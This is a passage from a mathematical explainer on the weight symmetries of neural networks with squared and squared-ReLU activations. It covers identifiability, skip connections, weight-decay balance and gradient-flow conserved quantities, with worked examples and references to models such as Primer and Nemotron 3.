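|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | [[1, 0], [0, 1]] | [[1, 1], [1, −1]] | [[1, 0], [0, 1]] |
| Network B | [[1, 1], [1, −1]] | ½·[[1, 1], [1, −1]] | [[1, 0], [1, −1]] |

For the input (2, 1), the numbers in the two networks are:

| | First hidden activations | Before the second square | Second hidden activations | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | (4, 1) | (5, 3) | (25, 9) | (25, 9) |
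| Network B | (9, 1) | (5, 4) | (25, 16) | (25, 9) |

Reordering and rescaling neurons cannot turn A into B, because A's input vectors lie along the axes and B's lie along the diagonals. In both networks, each block has two squared neurons and invertible matrices, so its function determines its weights up to these trivial symmetries. Going from A to B changes the functions of both blocks, and the changes cancel only in the final output.

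The numbers 3, 4 and 5 in the second table are not an accident. Let u = x₁² + x₂² and v = x₁² − x₂². The identity

u² = v² + (2x₁x₂)²

is the classical formula for right triangles with whole-number sides. It means that the combinations of u² and v² include a third square, (2x₁x₂)². A network can build the outputs from any two of the three squares, and Graziani shows that these are the only squares available, which explains why there are exactly three settings when complex weights are allowed. The mechanism needs a square in the second hidden layer. For powers of 3 or more, the corresponding identity A^r + B^r = C^r has no solution in non-constant polynomials without a common factor. This is Fermat's last theorem for polynomials, which is much easier than the one for whole numbers.

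Graziani also extends the example to wider and deeper networks. If all hidden layers and the output have the same width, at least 2, the input is at least that wide, and two consecutive activations are squares, then there are at least three inequivalent settings of complex weights that compute the same function.

Do such alternatives occur for generic weights? For two inputs, two squared hidden layers of width two and two outputs, a short calculation says no. Let ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ be the linear functions that the first hidden layer squares, and let the second weight matrix be [[α, β], [γ, δ]], so that

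q₁ = αℓ₁² + βℓ₂² and q₂ = γℓ₁² + δℓ₂².

Up to a constant factor, any third square among the combinations of q₁² and q₂² has the form q₁² − κ²q₂² = (q₁ − κq₂)(q₁ + κq₂) for some nonzero κ. For generic weights the two factors are coprime, so each must itself be a square. But the only squares among the combinations of ℓ₁² and ℓ₂² are multiples of those two, so one factor must have no ℓ₂² term and the other no ℓ₁² term. Then either β = κδ and α = −κγ, or β = −κδ and α = κγ, and both cases give αδ + βγ = 0. Network A meets this condition, since 1·(−1) + 1·1 = 0. Generic weights do not, so for them the network's function determines q₁ and q₂ up to order and scale, and then all the weights up to the trivial symmetries.

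Usevich and colleagues conjecture that generic weights are unique up to reordering and rescaling whenever the conditions of the localization theorem are met. They left this open because their method works only with ranks of Jacobians.

### Deep networks with other polynomial activations

For almost every polynomial activation of high enough degree, reordering the hidden neurons is the only symmetry of a network with one hidden layer. A recent result extends this to deep networks without biases or skip connections. According to the overview in *Polynomial Residual Networks are Generically Identifiable*, it covers networks with n neurons in every layer and almost every polynomial activation of degree at least 10n² − 9n + 4. This bound is the same as for one hidden layer and does not depend on depth.

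The known proofs for single powers also require very high degrees. One proof that only reordering and rescaling remain, again for constant width n, requires a degree above 6D² − 6D + 1 with D = 2n − 1, which is 2053 for width 10. At the same width, the localization theorem excludes other continuous freedom from degree 2 on. The large degrees are therefore needed only to rule out separate alternatives, and perhaps only because of how the proofs work.

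### Skip connections that remove the symmetries

A skip connection adds a layer's input to its output. In the residual networks that *Polynomial Residual Networks are Generically Identifiable* studies, every layer has the same width n, and each block computes

x + σ(Wx + b),

where W is a square matrix. Neuron i adds its activation to coordinate i of the input. Swapping two neurons would add their activations to the wrong coordinates. In an ordinary deep network, the next weight matrix can undo such a swap. With a skip connection, it cannot, because coordinate 1 then contains x₁ + σ(w₂·x) in place of x₁ + σ(w₁·x), and a matrix acting on the sums cannot separate the two parts. Rescaling fails for the same reason.

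The paper proves how little remains, for generic weights and any depth:

| Activation | Weights with the same function |
|---|---|
| almost every polynomial of degree 5 or more | only the original weights |
| z^r with r even | sign flips of each neuron's input weights and bias |
| z^r with r odd | only the original weights |

For single powers, the result requires r ≥ 3 with biases and r ≥ 2 without. A network with two blocks of width 2 and squared neurons without biases therefore has 2⁴ = 16 equivalent parameter settings. These are isolated points, so the Jacobian test finds no free directions. Sign flips can also appear in a shifted form. For σ(z) = (z + 1)⁴, replacing w by −w and b by −b − 2 preserves the function.

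The proof removes one block at a time, starting at the output, by comparing degrees. For squared neurons without biases, let p be the number that neuron i of the last block squares, and let u be coordinate i of that block's input. Suppose another network has the values p̃ and ũ and the same output. Then p² + u = p̃² + ũ, or

(p − p̃)(p + p̃) = ũ − u.

With L blocks, p has degree R = 2^(L−1) for generic weights, and u, ũ and p̃ have degree at most R. The terms of degree 2R must cancel, so p̃ has the same leading terms as p or −p. We can flip the sign of p̃ if necessary and assume that its leading terms match those of p, so p + p̃ has degree R. Without biases, p and p̃ are both zero at x = 0, so p − p̃ is either zero or has degree at least 1. If it had degree at least 1, (p − p̃)(p + p̃) would have degree at least R + 1, but this product equals ũ − u, which has degree at most R. Hence p̃ =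 p and ũ = u. Coordinate i of the last block's input has x_i as its only linear term, so the coordinates are linearly independent and p determines the neuron's input weights. The same argument then applies to the previous block.

With biases, p − p̃ could be a nonzero constant, and the two sides could have equal degrees. The theorem for biases therefore starts at degree 3, where the second factor is large enough to give a contradiction again.

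Special weights can still have continuous freedom. Take width 2 and two squared blocks without biases. In the first, only the second neuron is active, with input weights (α, 0). In the second, the neurons have input weights (γ, 0) and (β, 0). The output is

(x₁ + γ²x₁², x₂ + (α² + β²)x₁²),

so only α² + β² matters. It is the familiar rotation of two squared neurons, except that these two neurons are in different layers. They can mix because the first block leaves x₁ unchanged, and both neurons add a multiple of x₁² to the same coordinate.

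The result also assumes that we observe all n coordinates of the output. Suppose the network instead outputs a single number v·y, where y is the output of the last block and v is a vector of weights. If that block has input h, weight matrix W and squared neurons without biases, the number is v·h + h^T W^T diag(v) W h. Replacing W with QW leaves it unchanged whenever Q^T diag(v) Q = diag(v), so the last block's neurons can mix as they do in a single-output layer.

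### Transformer-style blocks keep them

The blocks in these theorems have no output matrix. In a transformer, the part of each layer that contains the neurons usually computes

x + W_out σ(W_in x),

with more neurons than coordinates in x. Reordering or rescaling the neurons, with W_out compensating as in an ordinary layer, leaves the second term unchanged, and it does not touch x. The block therefore keeps every internal reordering and rescaling, whatever the skip connection does.

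Symmetries that mix neurons also remain when a skip connection is added. Two blocks x + W_out σ(W_in x) compute the same function exactly when their layers W_out σ(W_in x) do, because the x terms cancel. The fiber of one block is therefore the fiber of an ordinary layer with equal numbers of inputs and outputs, so the earlier results on parallel output vectors and wide layers apply unchanged.

Some researchers suspect that skip connections make training easier by breaking the symmetries of the weights. *Polynomial Residual Networks are Generically Identifiable* shows that skip connections do break these symmetries in blocks without an output matrix, but does not test whether this makes training easier. In a transformer-style block, the symmetries within the layer remain, so breaking them cannot explain why skip connections help there.

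A stack of such blocks can even gain a symmetry. Suppose a matrix E maps the data to the vector h that enters the first block, and a matrix U maps the final h to the output. For any invertible matrix A, we can replace E by AE and U by UA⁻¹, and in every block W_in by W_in A⁻¹ and W_out by AW_out. Each block then computes Ah + AW_out σ(W_in h), which is A times its old output, and UA⁻¹ cancels the A at the end. This changes the input and output vectors of every neuron but none of the activations. The symmetry has n² dimensions, where n is the length of h. Normalization layers, which most transformers have, restrict which matrices A are allowed.

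## Squared ReLU: rescaling by the square

Squared ReLU, the squared activation that language models use in practice, sets negative inputs to zero before squaring: σ(z) = max(0, z)². Like the plain square, it allows free rescaling, though only by positive factors, but its neurons almost never mix, even with one output.

### Where language models use it

So, Mańke and colleagues (2021), in *Primer*, found squared ReLU through an automated search. Starting from copies of a standard transformer, the search altered the code of about 25,000 candidate models and favored those that predicted text best after a fixed amount of training. At 500 million weights, the resulting model, Primer, matched the T5 transformer with 4.2 times less computation. At 1.9 billion weights, it matched a standard transformer with a third of the computation. So and colleagues attribute most of these gains to squared ReLU,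 which they call the most effective change, and to an extra convolution in the attention layers.

NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a language model with 31.6 billion weights that uses squared ReLU in its mixture-of-experts layers. In each of these layers, a router picks 6 of 128 small networks, called experts, for each piece of text. The model's linear layers have no biases. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) scale the design up to 120 billion and 550 billion weights. In *Training nGPT*, Loshchilov and Ginsburg (2026) name squared ReLU as the activation of the Nemotron 3 architecture.

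Squared ReLU's main competitor is SwiGLU, whose hidden units multiply one linear function of the input by a smooth function of another. Loshchilov and Ginsburg compared the two in nGPT, a transformer whose weight vectors all have length 1. Huang and Schlag's *Deriving Activation Functions Using Integration* (2024) compared them in ordinary transformers of equal size and compute. *ParGLU* (2026) compared them in a small mixture-of-experts model.

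| Comparison | Total weights | Loss with squared ReLU | Loss with SwiGLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ParGLU* | 75 million | 3.048 | 3.064 |
| Huang and Schlag | 1.1 billion | 2.337 | 2.353 |
| Loshchilov and Ginsburg | 1 billion | 1.588 | 1.582 |
| Loshchilov and Ginsburg | 30 billion | 1.175 | 1.166 |

Only losses in the same row are comparable. The better activation differs between the results at about a billion weights, so it doesn't depend on size alone. The *ParGLU* result comes from a single random seed, and a layer that combined both kinds of hidden unit had a lower loss than either, 3.019. In nGPT, SwiGLU's advantage in training loss grew from 0.42 per cent at 1 billion weights to 0.99 per cent at 30 billion. Loshchilov and Ginsburg estimate that a one per cent lower loss is equivalent to 20 to 25 per cent of the training time. They recommend SwiGLU for future nGPT models, although it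 ran up to 5 per cent slower.

### The size of a neuron

For any c > 0, max(0, cz)² = c²·max(0, z)². We can therefore rescale a neuron in the same way as a plain squared one, multiplying its bias along with its input weights:

(a, w, b) → (c^(−2)·a, c·w, c·b), with c > 0.

A negative c doesn't work, because w and −w now respond to opposite halves of the input space.

Take a neuron without a bias and write w = ‖w‖u, where u has length 1. Its contribution to the output is

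‖w‖²·a·max(0, u·x)².

So rescaling leaves two things fixed, the direction u and the vector ‖w‖²a. The length of that vector,

size = ‖w‖²·‖a‖,

is the longest output that the neuron can produce for an input of length 1. It is the right measure for comparing the neurons of a layer.

People used to ordinary ReLU may compute ‖w‖·‖a‖ instead. For ReLU that is correct, because its rescaling divides the output weights by c. For squared ReLU, it can put neurons in the wrong order:

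| | ‖w‖ | ‖a‖ | ReLU's formula, ‖w‖·‖a‖ | True size, ‖w‖²·‖a‖ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 5 | 1 | 5 | 25 |
| Neuron B | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |

ReLU's formula, the product of the incoming and outgoing weight norms, gives B twice the size of A, although A is larger. The product also depends on how the weights are scaled, so the function doesn't determine it. Rescaling A by c = 1/5 changes its norms from 5 and 1 to 1 and 25, which raises the product from 5 to 25 without changing what the network computes.

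With a bias, ‖w‖²·‖a‖ is still invariant, and so is b/‖w‖, which determines how far the neuron's boundary lies from the origin. But ‖w‖²·‖a‖ is no longer the size of the neuron's largest output on inputs of length 1, because the bias shifts the activation.

In a large model, the lengths of w and a may not be enough to measure a neuron's size. If the normalization before the layer multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain, we first have to multiply the entries of w by these gains. In Nemotron 3 Super, a matrix D also compresses a layer's 4096 inputs to 1024 before they reach the experts the router chooses, and a matrix E expands the experts' combined output back to 4096. Changing the coordinates of the 1024-dimensional space and adjusting D, E and the experts to match would alter the lengths of w and a but not the function. The neuron's effective input vector is D^T w and its effective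 output vector is Ea, so its size is ‖D^T w‖²·‖Ea‖.

The size is easier to find in nGPT, where w and a both have length 1 and a separate learned number s multiplies w·x before the activation. The neuron's size is then s². Loshchilov and Ginsburg point out that this scale changes the output quadratically and does not affect which inputs activate the neuron. nGPT also normalizes the output of the whole block, so multiplying every neuron's size by the same factor changes nothing.

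### The balance that weight decay imposes

Weight decay pulls every weight towards zero during training. In its simplest form, it adds a penalty λ(‖w‖² + ‖a‖²) for each neuron to the loss. The data cannot distinguish between the rescaled versions of a neuron, but the penalty can. Under rescaling it becomes

c²‖w‖² + c^(−4)‖a‖²

times λ. The derivative with respect to c, at c = 1, is 2‖w‖² − 4‖a‖². A neuron whose penalty cannot be lowered by rescaling therefore satisfies

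‖w‖² = 2‖a‖².

At every minimum of the total loss, each neuron meets this condition, because otherwise rescaling the neuron slightly would lower the penalty and leave the rest of the loss unchanged.

We can now express the penalty through the size alone. Let s = ‖w‖²·‖a‖. Substituting ‖w‖² = 2‖a‖² gives s = 2‖a‖³, so ‖a‖² = (s/2)^(2/3), and the total is

‖w‖² + ‖a‖² = 3‖a‖² = 3·(s/2)^(2/3) ≈ 1.89·s^(2/3).

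For neuron A, s = 25. Balancing gives ‖a‖² = 12.5^(2/3) = 5.39 and ‖w‖² = 10.77, so ‖a‖ = 2.32 and ‖w‖ = 3.28. The sum of squared norms falls from 5² + 1² = 26 to 16.16 for A, and from 29 to 13.92 for B. After balancing, ReLU's formula gives 7.62 for A and 6.56 for B, which is the right order. The formula is wrong here but still ranks neurons correctly when they are exactly balanced, which could hide the mistake until someone applies it to an unbalanced network.

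| | ReLU | Squared ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Output weights under rescaling by c | divided by c | divided by c² |
| Size s | ‖w‖·‖a‖ | ‖w‖²·‖a‖ |
| Balance | ‖w‖² = ‖a‖² | ‖w‖² = 2‖a‖² |
| Smallest ‖w‖² + ‖a‖² | 2s | 1.89·s^(2/3) |

Because the weight decay penalty of a squared-ReLU neuron grows as the 2/3 power of its size, decay favors merging neurons that have the same directions. Two such neurons of size 12.5 have a total penalty of 20.36, while a single neuron of size 25 has a penalty of 16.16. Merging ReLU neurons doesn't change the penalty, which is 2s for either one neuron of size s or two of size s/2.

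Weight decay also works against very small squared-ReLU neurons. If we shrink all of a neuron's weights by a factor of 10, the decay term shrinks by 10, but the gradients of the loss on the data shrink by about 100, because each contains a product of two of the neuron's weights. Below some size, decay outweighs these gradients and the neuron shrinks toward zero. For ReLU, both shrink by 10, so being small is no disadvantage in itself.

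The optimizer complicates these results. Nemotron 3 Super used AdamW, which divides each weight's gradient by its typical size but applies decay without this division. Let r_j be the typical gradient size for weight j. If the weights have settled, the same reasoning gives a weighted balance:

sum of r_j·w_j² = 2 × sum of r_j·a_j².

With AdamW, the simple rule holds only if the input and output weights have similar typical gradients. For example, if the input weights' gradients are typically twice as large, the balance is ‖w‖² = ‖a‖². Because AdamW divides gradients by their typical size, it also strengthens small ones, which partly protects small neurons.

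Measuring trained models could test the balance, but the available evidence is indirect. While training Nemotron 3 Super, NVIDIA noticed that some neurons in the experts had input weights shrinking towards zero, and that their output weights were shrinking too. Balanced neurons would behave this way, but decay would also shrink both vectors of any neuron that receives no gradient, balanced or not. NVIDIA suspects that its low-precision number format speeds up the shrinking. The format cannot be the only cause, because a similar pattern appeared in Nemotron 3 Nano, which the company trained at higher precision.

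### Why the neurons no longer mix

With one output, plain squared neurons can mix through the group O(p,q). To see what changes, consider

f(x) = max(0, x₁)² + max(0, x₂)².

Rotating both input vectors by 45 degrees gives ½·max(0, x₁ + x₂)² + ½·max(0, x₂ − x₁)². At x = (1, 0), the original network outputs 1 and the rotated one outputs ½. With plain squares, the second neuron would have contributed the missing ½, but here its input is negative, so it outputs zero.

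The second derivatives show why no other rotation works either. Squared ReLU has a continuous first derivative, 2·max(0, z), but its second derivative jumps from 0 to 2 at z = 0. Each neuron therefore leaves a mark on the function along its own hyperplane, the set of inputs where w·x + b = 0. On the inactive side, the neuron adds nothing to the matrix of second derivatives of output k. On the active side, it adds

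2a_k·ww^T,

where a_k is its weight into that output. In f, the jumps lie along the lines x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 0. After the rotation, they lie along the two diagonals, so the function must have changed. A layer of plain squares has no jumps, so nothing marks the position of a single neuron.

We can find the neurons from the jumps. A neuron with w = (1, 2), a = 3 and no bias produces a jump of 6·[[1, 2], [2, 4]] along the line x₁ + 2x₂ = 0. The line gives the direction of w up to sign. Measured along that direction, the jump is 6·5 = 30, twice the neuron's size ‖w‖²·|a| = 15.

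Suppose two networks, each with m neurons, compute the same function, and that in the first network no output vector is zero and no two neurons share a hyperplane. The function then has jumps across m distinct hyperplanes. The second network needs one neuron for each, so its neurons have the same hyperplanes as those of the first. The jumps must also match, which determines each neuron's ‖w‖²a up to sign. Only the side of the hyperplane on which each neuron is active is still undetermined.

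This holds for any number of outputs and any number of neurons. A single-output layer of squared ReLU neurons can be much wider than its input without any continuous mixing, whereas continuous mixing is already possible with two quadratic neurons.

Part of the old freedom survives in a hidden form. For neurons without biases,

max(0, z)² = ½z² + ½z|z|.

The first term is the same for z and −z, and the second changes sign. Adding f(x) and f(−x) cancels the second terms and leaves the sum of the a_i(w_i·x)², which is a layer of plain squares. The neurons of that layer could rotate freely, but the z|z| terms prevent this in the squared-ReLU layer.

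### Reversing a group of neurons

The active side of a neuron is usually fixed as well, but there are exceptions. They come from the identity

z² = max(0, z)² + max(0, −z)².

Since max(0, z)² + max(0, −z)² = z², the term a·max(0, z)² equals −a·max(0, −z)² + az². So we can reverse a neuron, by changing the signs of w, b and a, if something else in the network supplies the missing az². Other reversed neurons can do this. We can reverse a group of neurons together when the sum of their terms a_i(w_i·x + b_i)² is zero, or a constant that we can add to the output bias.

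The smallest example with biases has one input and three neurons:

max(0, x + 1)² − 2·max(0, x)² + max(0, x − 1)².

This function is 0 up to x = −1, rises smoothly, and stays at 2 from x = 1. The corresponding plain squares add up to a constant, since (x + 1)² − 2x² + (x − 1)² = 2. The same function is therefore

2 − max(0, −x − 1)² + 2·max(0, −x)² − max(0, 1 − x)².

At x = 0 both versions give 1. At x = 5 the first version's neurons sum to 36 − 50 + 16 = 2, while every neuron in the second is off and its output is just the bias of 2. The two networks compute the same function, but at x = 5 the neurons produce all of the output in the first and none of it in the second.

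Without biases, a reversible group needs at least four neurons if no two input vectors are parallel, because the squares of three linear functions with such input vectors are always linearly independent. The relation x₁² + x₂² − ½(x₁ + x₂)² − ½(x₂ − x₁)² = 0, which also explains the rotation of plain squares, gives a group of four. For squared ReLU, this relation allows only one alternative, with all four neurons reversed, and the weights cannot change gradually from one version to the other without changing the network's function.

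Ordinary ReLU has the same kind of exception, based on the identity z = max(0, z) − max(0, −z). There the reversed neurons keep their output weights, and the leftover terms are linear. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks*, proves that for one hidden layer this identity is the only source of symmetries beyond the immediate ones. One example is the network

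max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 2) + max(0, −x₁ − 1) + max(0, −x₂ − 1) − 6,

in which all three neurons can be reversed if the output bias changes from −6 to −10. The example contradicts an earlier lemma, under which these weights would have allowed only reordering and rescaling. Still, Ramakrishnan shows that the weights with no other symmetries are dense, so a tiny change is enough to reach them from any network.

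The exception is rarer for squared ReLU because quadratic terms have more coefficients that must cancel. For a group of neurons without biases and with one output, reversing ReLU neurons imposes n conditions, where n is the number of inputs, while reversing squared ReLU neurons imposes n(n + 1)/2. A Nemotron 3 Nano layer has 2688 inputs, which gives 2688 conditions for ReLU and about 3.6 million for squared ReLU. If the input vectors are linearly independent, no group can be reversed. This is the generic case for a single Nano expert, which has 1856 neurons, fewer than its 2688 inputs.

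### Neurons that are active on all the data

The argument about jumps requires comparing two networks on both sides of every hyperplane. If all the data lie on one side of a neuron's hyperplane, there is no jump to observe. A neuron that is active on all the data behaves there as a plain squared neuron, so such neurons can be mixed in the same way as plain squares, provided they are still active on all the data after mixing.

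If all inputs to the earlier network max(0, x₁)² + max(0, x₂)² have directions between 30 and 60 degrees from the x₁ axis, both neurons are always active. We can then rotate their weight vectors together by up to 30 degrees either way without changing any output on these inputs. Beyond that, one of the neurons turns off for part of the data. Even within that limit, the outputs can change on other inputs. For example, after a counterclockwise rotation by 30 degrees, the output at (1, 0) is 0.75 instead of 1.

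So this freedom usually preserves the function only on the data. It preserves the whole network's function on every input if an earlier layer guarantees the restriction. For instance, the outputs of a squared ReLU layer are never negative, so a neuron in the next layer with no negative weights and no negative bias is always active. With neither biases nor such a guarantee, no neuron is active on every input, since a neuron that is active at x is inactive at −x.

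If a neuron is off on all the data, its output vector can take any value, and its input vector can take any value that keeps the neuron off, without changing the network's outputs on that data. Huang and Schlag warn that squared ReLU, like ReLU, can leave neurons permanently inactive, because they receive no gradient from negative inputs.

Always-active neurons can also supply the terms az² that reversed neurons leave behind. For inputs with x₁ ≥ 0 and x₂ ≥ 0, the networks

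max(0, x₁ − x₂)² + max(0, x₁ + x₂)² + max(0, x₁)²

and

−max(0, x₂ − x₁)² + 3·max(0, x₁)² + 2·max(0, x₂)²

give the same output. At (1, 2), both give 10, and at (2, 1), both give 14. The neuron that detects x₁ > x₂ in the first network has become one that detects x₂ > x₁, and the always-active neurons have made up the difference.

In ReLU networks, the counterpart is a neuron that acts as a linear function on all inputs it can receive. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* describes the symmetries that such neurons create in networks with one hidden layer, non-negative inputs and generic weights. Suppose r neurons are always active. If r is smaller than both the number of inputs and the number of outputs, none of the other neurons can be reversed, but the weights still have r² free dimensions besides rescaling. Of these, r come from shifting biases into the output bias and r(r − 1)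 from mixing. If r equals the number of inputs and there are at least as many outputs, each of the other neurons can be reversed independently.

Squared ReLU is more rigid than ReLU in both respects. With one output and linearly independent input vectors, r always-active neurons have r(r − 1)/2 dimensions of mixing, half as many as for ReLU. With several outputs, they can mix only if their output vectors are parallel, whereas linear neurons can mix whatever their output vectors are. To absorb any set of reversals, the always-active neurons need to produce every quadratic form in the inputs. Neurons with pre-activations x_j and x_j + x_k do this on non-negative inputs, but it takes n(n + 1)/2 of them, compared with n for ReLU. A Nemotron 3 Nano layer, which has 2688 inputs, would need over 3.6 million always-active neurons.

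## Which of the equivalent weights training arrives at

Plain squared neurons with one output can mix without changing the network's function, so each function has infinitely many equivalent sets of weights. These sets all have the same loss on the data, so which one a training run reaches depends on the starting weights, the path from there, and any penalty on the weights.

### Inner products that training cannot change

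Suppose each output weight stays fixed at s_i = +1 or −1, so that M = W^T S W. Suppose also that training follows gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The loss depends on the weights only through M. Let G be the symmetric matrix of the loss's derivatives with respect to the entries of M. Gradient flow then moves neuron i according to

dw_i/dt = −2s_i·Gw_i.

All neurons share the same G, and only the sign differs. The inner product of two neurons therefore changes at the rate

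d(w_i·w_j)/dt = −2(s_i + s_j)·w_i^T G w_j.

Gradient flow conserves the inner product between the input weight vectors of any two neurons whose output weights are +1 and −1, whatever the data and the loss.

For x₁² − x₂², these inner products determine where training ends. The fiber contains the family w₁ = (cosh t, sinh t), w₂ = (sinh t, cosh t), along which w₁·w₂ = 2 sinh t cosh t = sinh 2t takes every real value exactly once. If training reaches this function, neurons that start with inner product 0.01 end 89.4 degrees apart, and neurons that start with inner product 10 end 5.7 degrees apart.

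With p positive and q negative neurons, there are pq conserved inner products, the same as the number of independent hyperbolic rotations in O(p,q). If the neurons are linearly independent, every small hyperbolic rotation changes at least one of these products, so the starting weights, which set the products, leave no continuous freedom to apply these rotations. The freedom to rotate neurons of the same sign among themselves remains.

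*Symmetries, flat minima, and the conserved quantities of gradient flow* explains this difference with a general rule. Suppose a matrix X generates a linear symmetry of the loss, so that W + εXW has the same loss as W to first order in ε. Then gradient flow conserves the sum of X_ij(w_i·w_j) over all i and j. For a hyperbolic rotation, X_ij = X_ji, so the sum is twice the inner product of the two neurons. For an ordinary rotation, X_ij = −X_ji, so the terms cancel and the sum is zero for any weights, which means its conservation doesn't constrain them.

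Rotations still restrict how the neurons move. For two neurons of equal sign, gradient flow satisfies

w_i·(dw_j/dt) = w_j·(dw_i/dt).

For each input k, the weights w_ik and w_jk are the coordinates of a point in a plane. The condition is that the angular momenta of these points about the origin add up to zero. The neurons can still end up rotated, much as a falling cat turns over with zero total angular momentum. The final rotation depends on the whole path the weights take.

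### The starting weights choose the rotation

The equation for dw_i/dt keeps its form if we replace W by QW, where Q is an orthogonal matrix that mixes only neurons of equal sign. So if training leads from W to W′, it also leads from QW to QW′. If the starting weights are independent Gaussians with equal variance, W and QW are equally likely starting points, so W′ and QW′ are equally likely results. Two runs with different random seeds can therefore learn the same M with quite different neurons.

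In one example, there are two positive neurons, and the loss is the squared distance between M and the target matrix [[2, 1], [1, 2]]. If the neurons start along the axes, at (α, 0) and (0, α) for a small positive α, the weight matrix stays symmetric and ends at the square root of the target. The neurons are then (1.37, 0.37) and (0.37, 1.37), which are 60 degrees apart. If they start along the diagonals, at (α, α)/√2 and (α, −α)/√2, they end at (1.22, 1.22) and (0.71, −0.71), which are perpendicular. These final neurons are eigenvectors of M only because they started along eigenvectors of the target.

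The argument about QW also holds for ordinary gradient descent with finite steps, but the conserved inner products drift slightly. With step size η, each step changes the inner product of a positive and a negative neuron by −4η²·w_i^T G² w_j. Neither result holds for optimizers such as Adam, because they scale the gradient of each weight separately, while a rotation mixes the weights.

Typical starting weights make the conserved products small. For random vectors of length about 1 with 400 entries, a typical inner product has magnitude 0.05. More generally, *Symmetries, flat minima, and the conserved quantities of gradient flow* reports that common ways of choosing the starting weights confine conserved quantities to a small range, so gradient flow reaches only a small part of the set of minima.

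If training also changes the output weights, the inner products are no longer conserved, because their rate of change becomes −2(a_i + a_j)·w_i^T G w_j. The rescaling symmetry now supplies a conserved quantity for each neuron, ‖w‖² − 2a². If 2a² is larger than ‖w‖² at the start, a can never reach zero, so the output weight keeps its sign throughout training.

### Decay on the input weights

Return to fixed output weights and add the penalty λ(‖w₁‖² + … + ‖w_m‖²) to the loss. This adds −2λw_i to the velocity of each neuron. For a positive and a negative neuron, we get

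d(w_i·w_j)/dt = −4λ(w_i·w_j),

so the formerly conserved inner products shrink like e^(−4λt). Wherever training comes to rest, every positive neuron is perpendicular to every negative one.

M equals P − N, where P is the sum of w_i·w_i^T over the positive neurons and N is the same sum over the negative ones. The total squared weight is the trace of P plus the trace of N. If the weight vectors of the two groups are perpendicular to each other, P has exactly the positive eigenvalues of M with their eigenvectors, and N has the negative ones with their signs reversed. The total is then the sum of the absolute values of M's eigenvalues, which is the nuclear norm of M.

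No network with the same M has a smaller total. *The Nuclear Route* (Erba, Troiani and colleagues, 2025) proves this with the triangle inequality. The nuclear norm of P − N is at most the sum of the nuclear norms of P and N, which equal their traces because neither matrix has negative eigenvalues. Minimizing the loss plus weight decay over the weights is therefore equivalent to minimizing the loss plus λ times M's nuclear norm over M. The paper proves this equivalence for layers with at least as many positive neurons as inputs and at least as many negative neurons as inputs, which can produce every symmetric M.

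For x₁² − x₂², a hyperbolic rotation by t gives a total squared weight of 2cosh 2t, which has its minimum, 2, at t = 0 and is about 22,026 at t = 5. Weight decay removes the unbounded growth that these rotations allow.

Weight decay does not remove the ordinary rotations, because they leave the total squared weight unchanged. For 4x₁² + x₂², whose matrix is M = diag(4, 1), the total squared weight is 5 at every rotation angle. In general, decay determines P and N but not the neurons that produce them, so the weights that minimize the total still form an O(p)×O(q) family.

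Weight decay does affect M itself. Suppose the loss is the squared distance between M and diag(4, 1), and λ = 2. The penalty lowers each eigenvalue by λ/2 = 1 but not below zero, so training arrives at diag(3, 0), which a single neuron can compute. Weight decay on the neurons therefore favors low-rank matrices.

Dong and Cheng argue that any tendency of training toward simple solutions should be defined in terms of the function, not one choice of weights. They measure a function's complexity by the smallest penalty among its equivalent weights. When the penalty is the sum of squared input weights and the output weights are fixed, this minimum is the nuclear norm, but only if the equivalent weights include those obtained by mixing neurons. Their general theory leaves out this mixing, so it would assign different complexities to networks that compute the same function.

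### Decay on the output weights as well

Decay on both sets of weights does favor some rotations over others. With the penalty λ(‖w‖² + a²) for each neuron, the conserved quantity ‖w‖² − 2a² also shrinks like e^(−4λt). Training therefore ends at the balance ‖w‖² = 2a², where the penalty on a neuron of size s = ‖w‖²·|a| is 1.89λs^(2/3), as for squared ReLU. The total penalty now depends on how M is divided among the neurons.

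We can find the equivalent network with the smallest weight penalty by considering two neurons at a time. To compare them, we rescale each neuron so that its output weight is ±1, and we measure its size by the squared length of its input weight vector.

- If the neurons have equal signs, rotating them keeps the sum of their sizes fixed. The sizes are furthest apart when the neurons are perpendicular. The curve s^(2/3) bends downward, so moving two sizes apart while keeping their sum lowers the total cost.
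- If they have opposite signs, a hyperbolic rotation keeps the difference of their sizes fixed. Both sizes are smallest when the neurons are perpendicular. If the neurons are parallel, they can merge into one cheaper neuron.

A network with two neurons that are not perpendicular therefore never has the lowest penalty. When all neurons are perpendicular, Mw_i = ±‖w_i‖²·w_i, because every other neuron contributes zero. So in a network with the lowest penalty, the neurons are eigenvectors of M, and their squared norms are the absolute values of the corresponding eigenvalues.

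The example diag(4, 1) shows how much the rotation matters (for λ = 1):

| Rotation away from the eigenvectors | Sizes of the two neurons | Cost with fixed output weights | Cost with decay on both sets of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 4 and 1 | 5 | 6.65 |
| 15° | 3.80 and 1.20 | 5 | 6.74 |
| 30° | 3.25 and 1.75 | 5 | 6.89 |
| 45° | 2.50 and 2.50 | 5 | 6.96 |

The penalty favours the eigenvectors only weakly, since its largest value over all rotations is less than 5 per cent above its smallest. The loss on the data is the same for every rotation, so only the penalty turns the neurons toward the eigenvectors. They turn at a speed proportional to λ and may still be far from the eigenvectors when training stops.

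The preference for eigenvectors is even weaker when the eigenvalues are close. For diag(1.1, 1), the weight-decay penalty differs by only 0.001 out of 3.90 between the eigenvectors and the 45-degree mixture. For x₁² + x₂², where the eigenvalues are equal, every rotation has the same penalty, so the neurons can still rotate freely even with decay on all weights.

Because s^(2/3) rises steeply near zero, this penalty also suppresses small eigenvalues more strongly than the nuclear norm does. But it is not a convex function of M, so the results about nuclear-norm training don't carry over to it. The training studies below all fix the output weights, and none of them tests whether the neurons turn into eigenvectors.

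### Training as the recovery of a matrix

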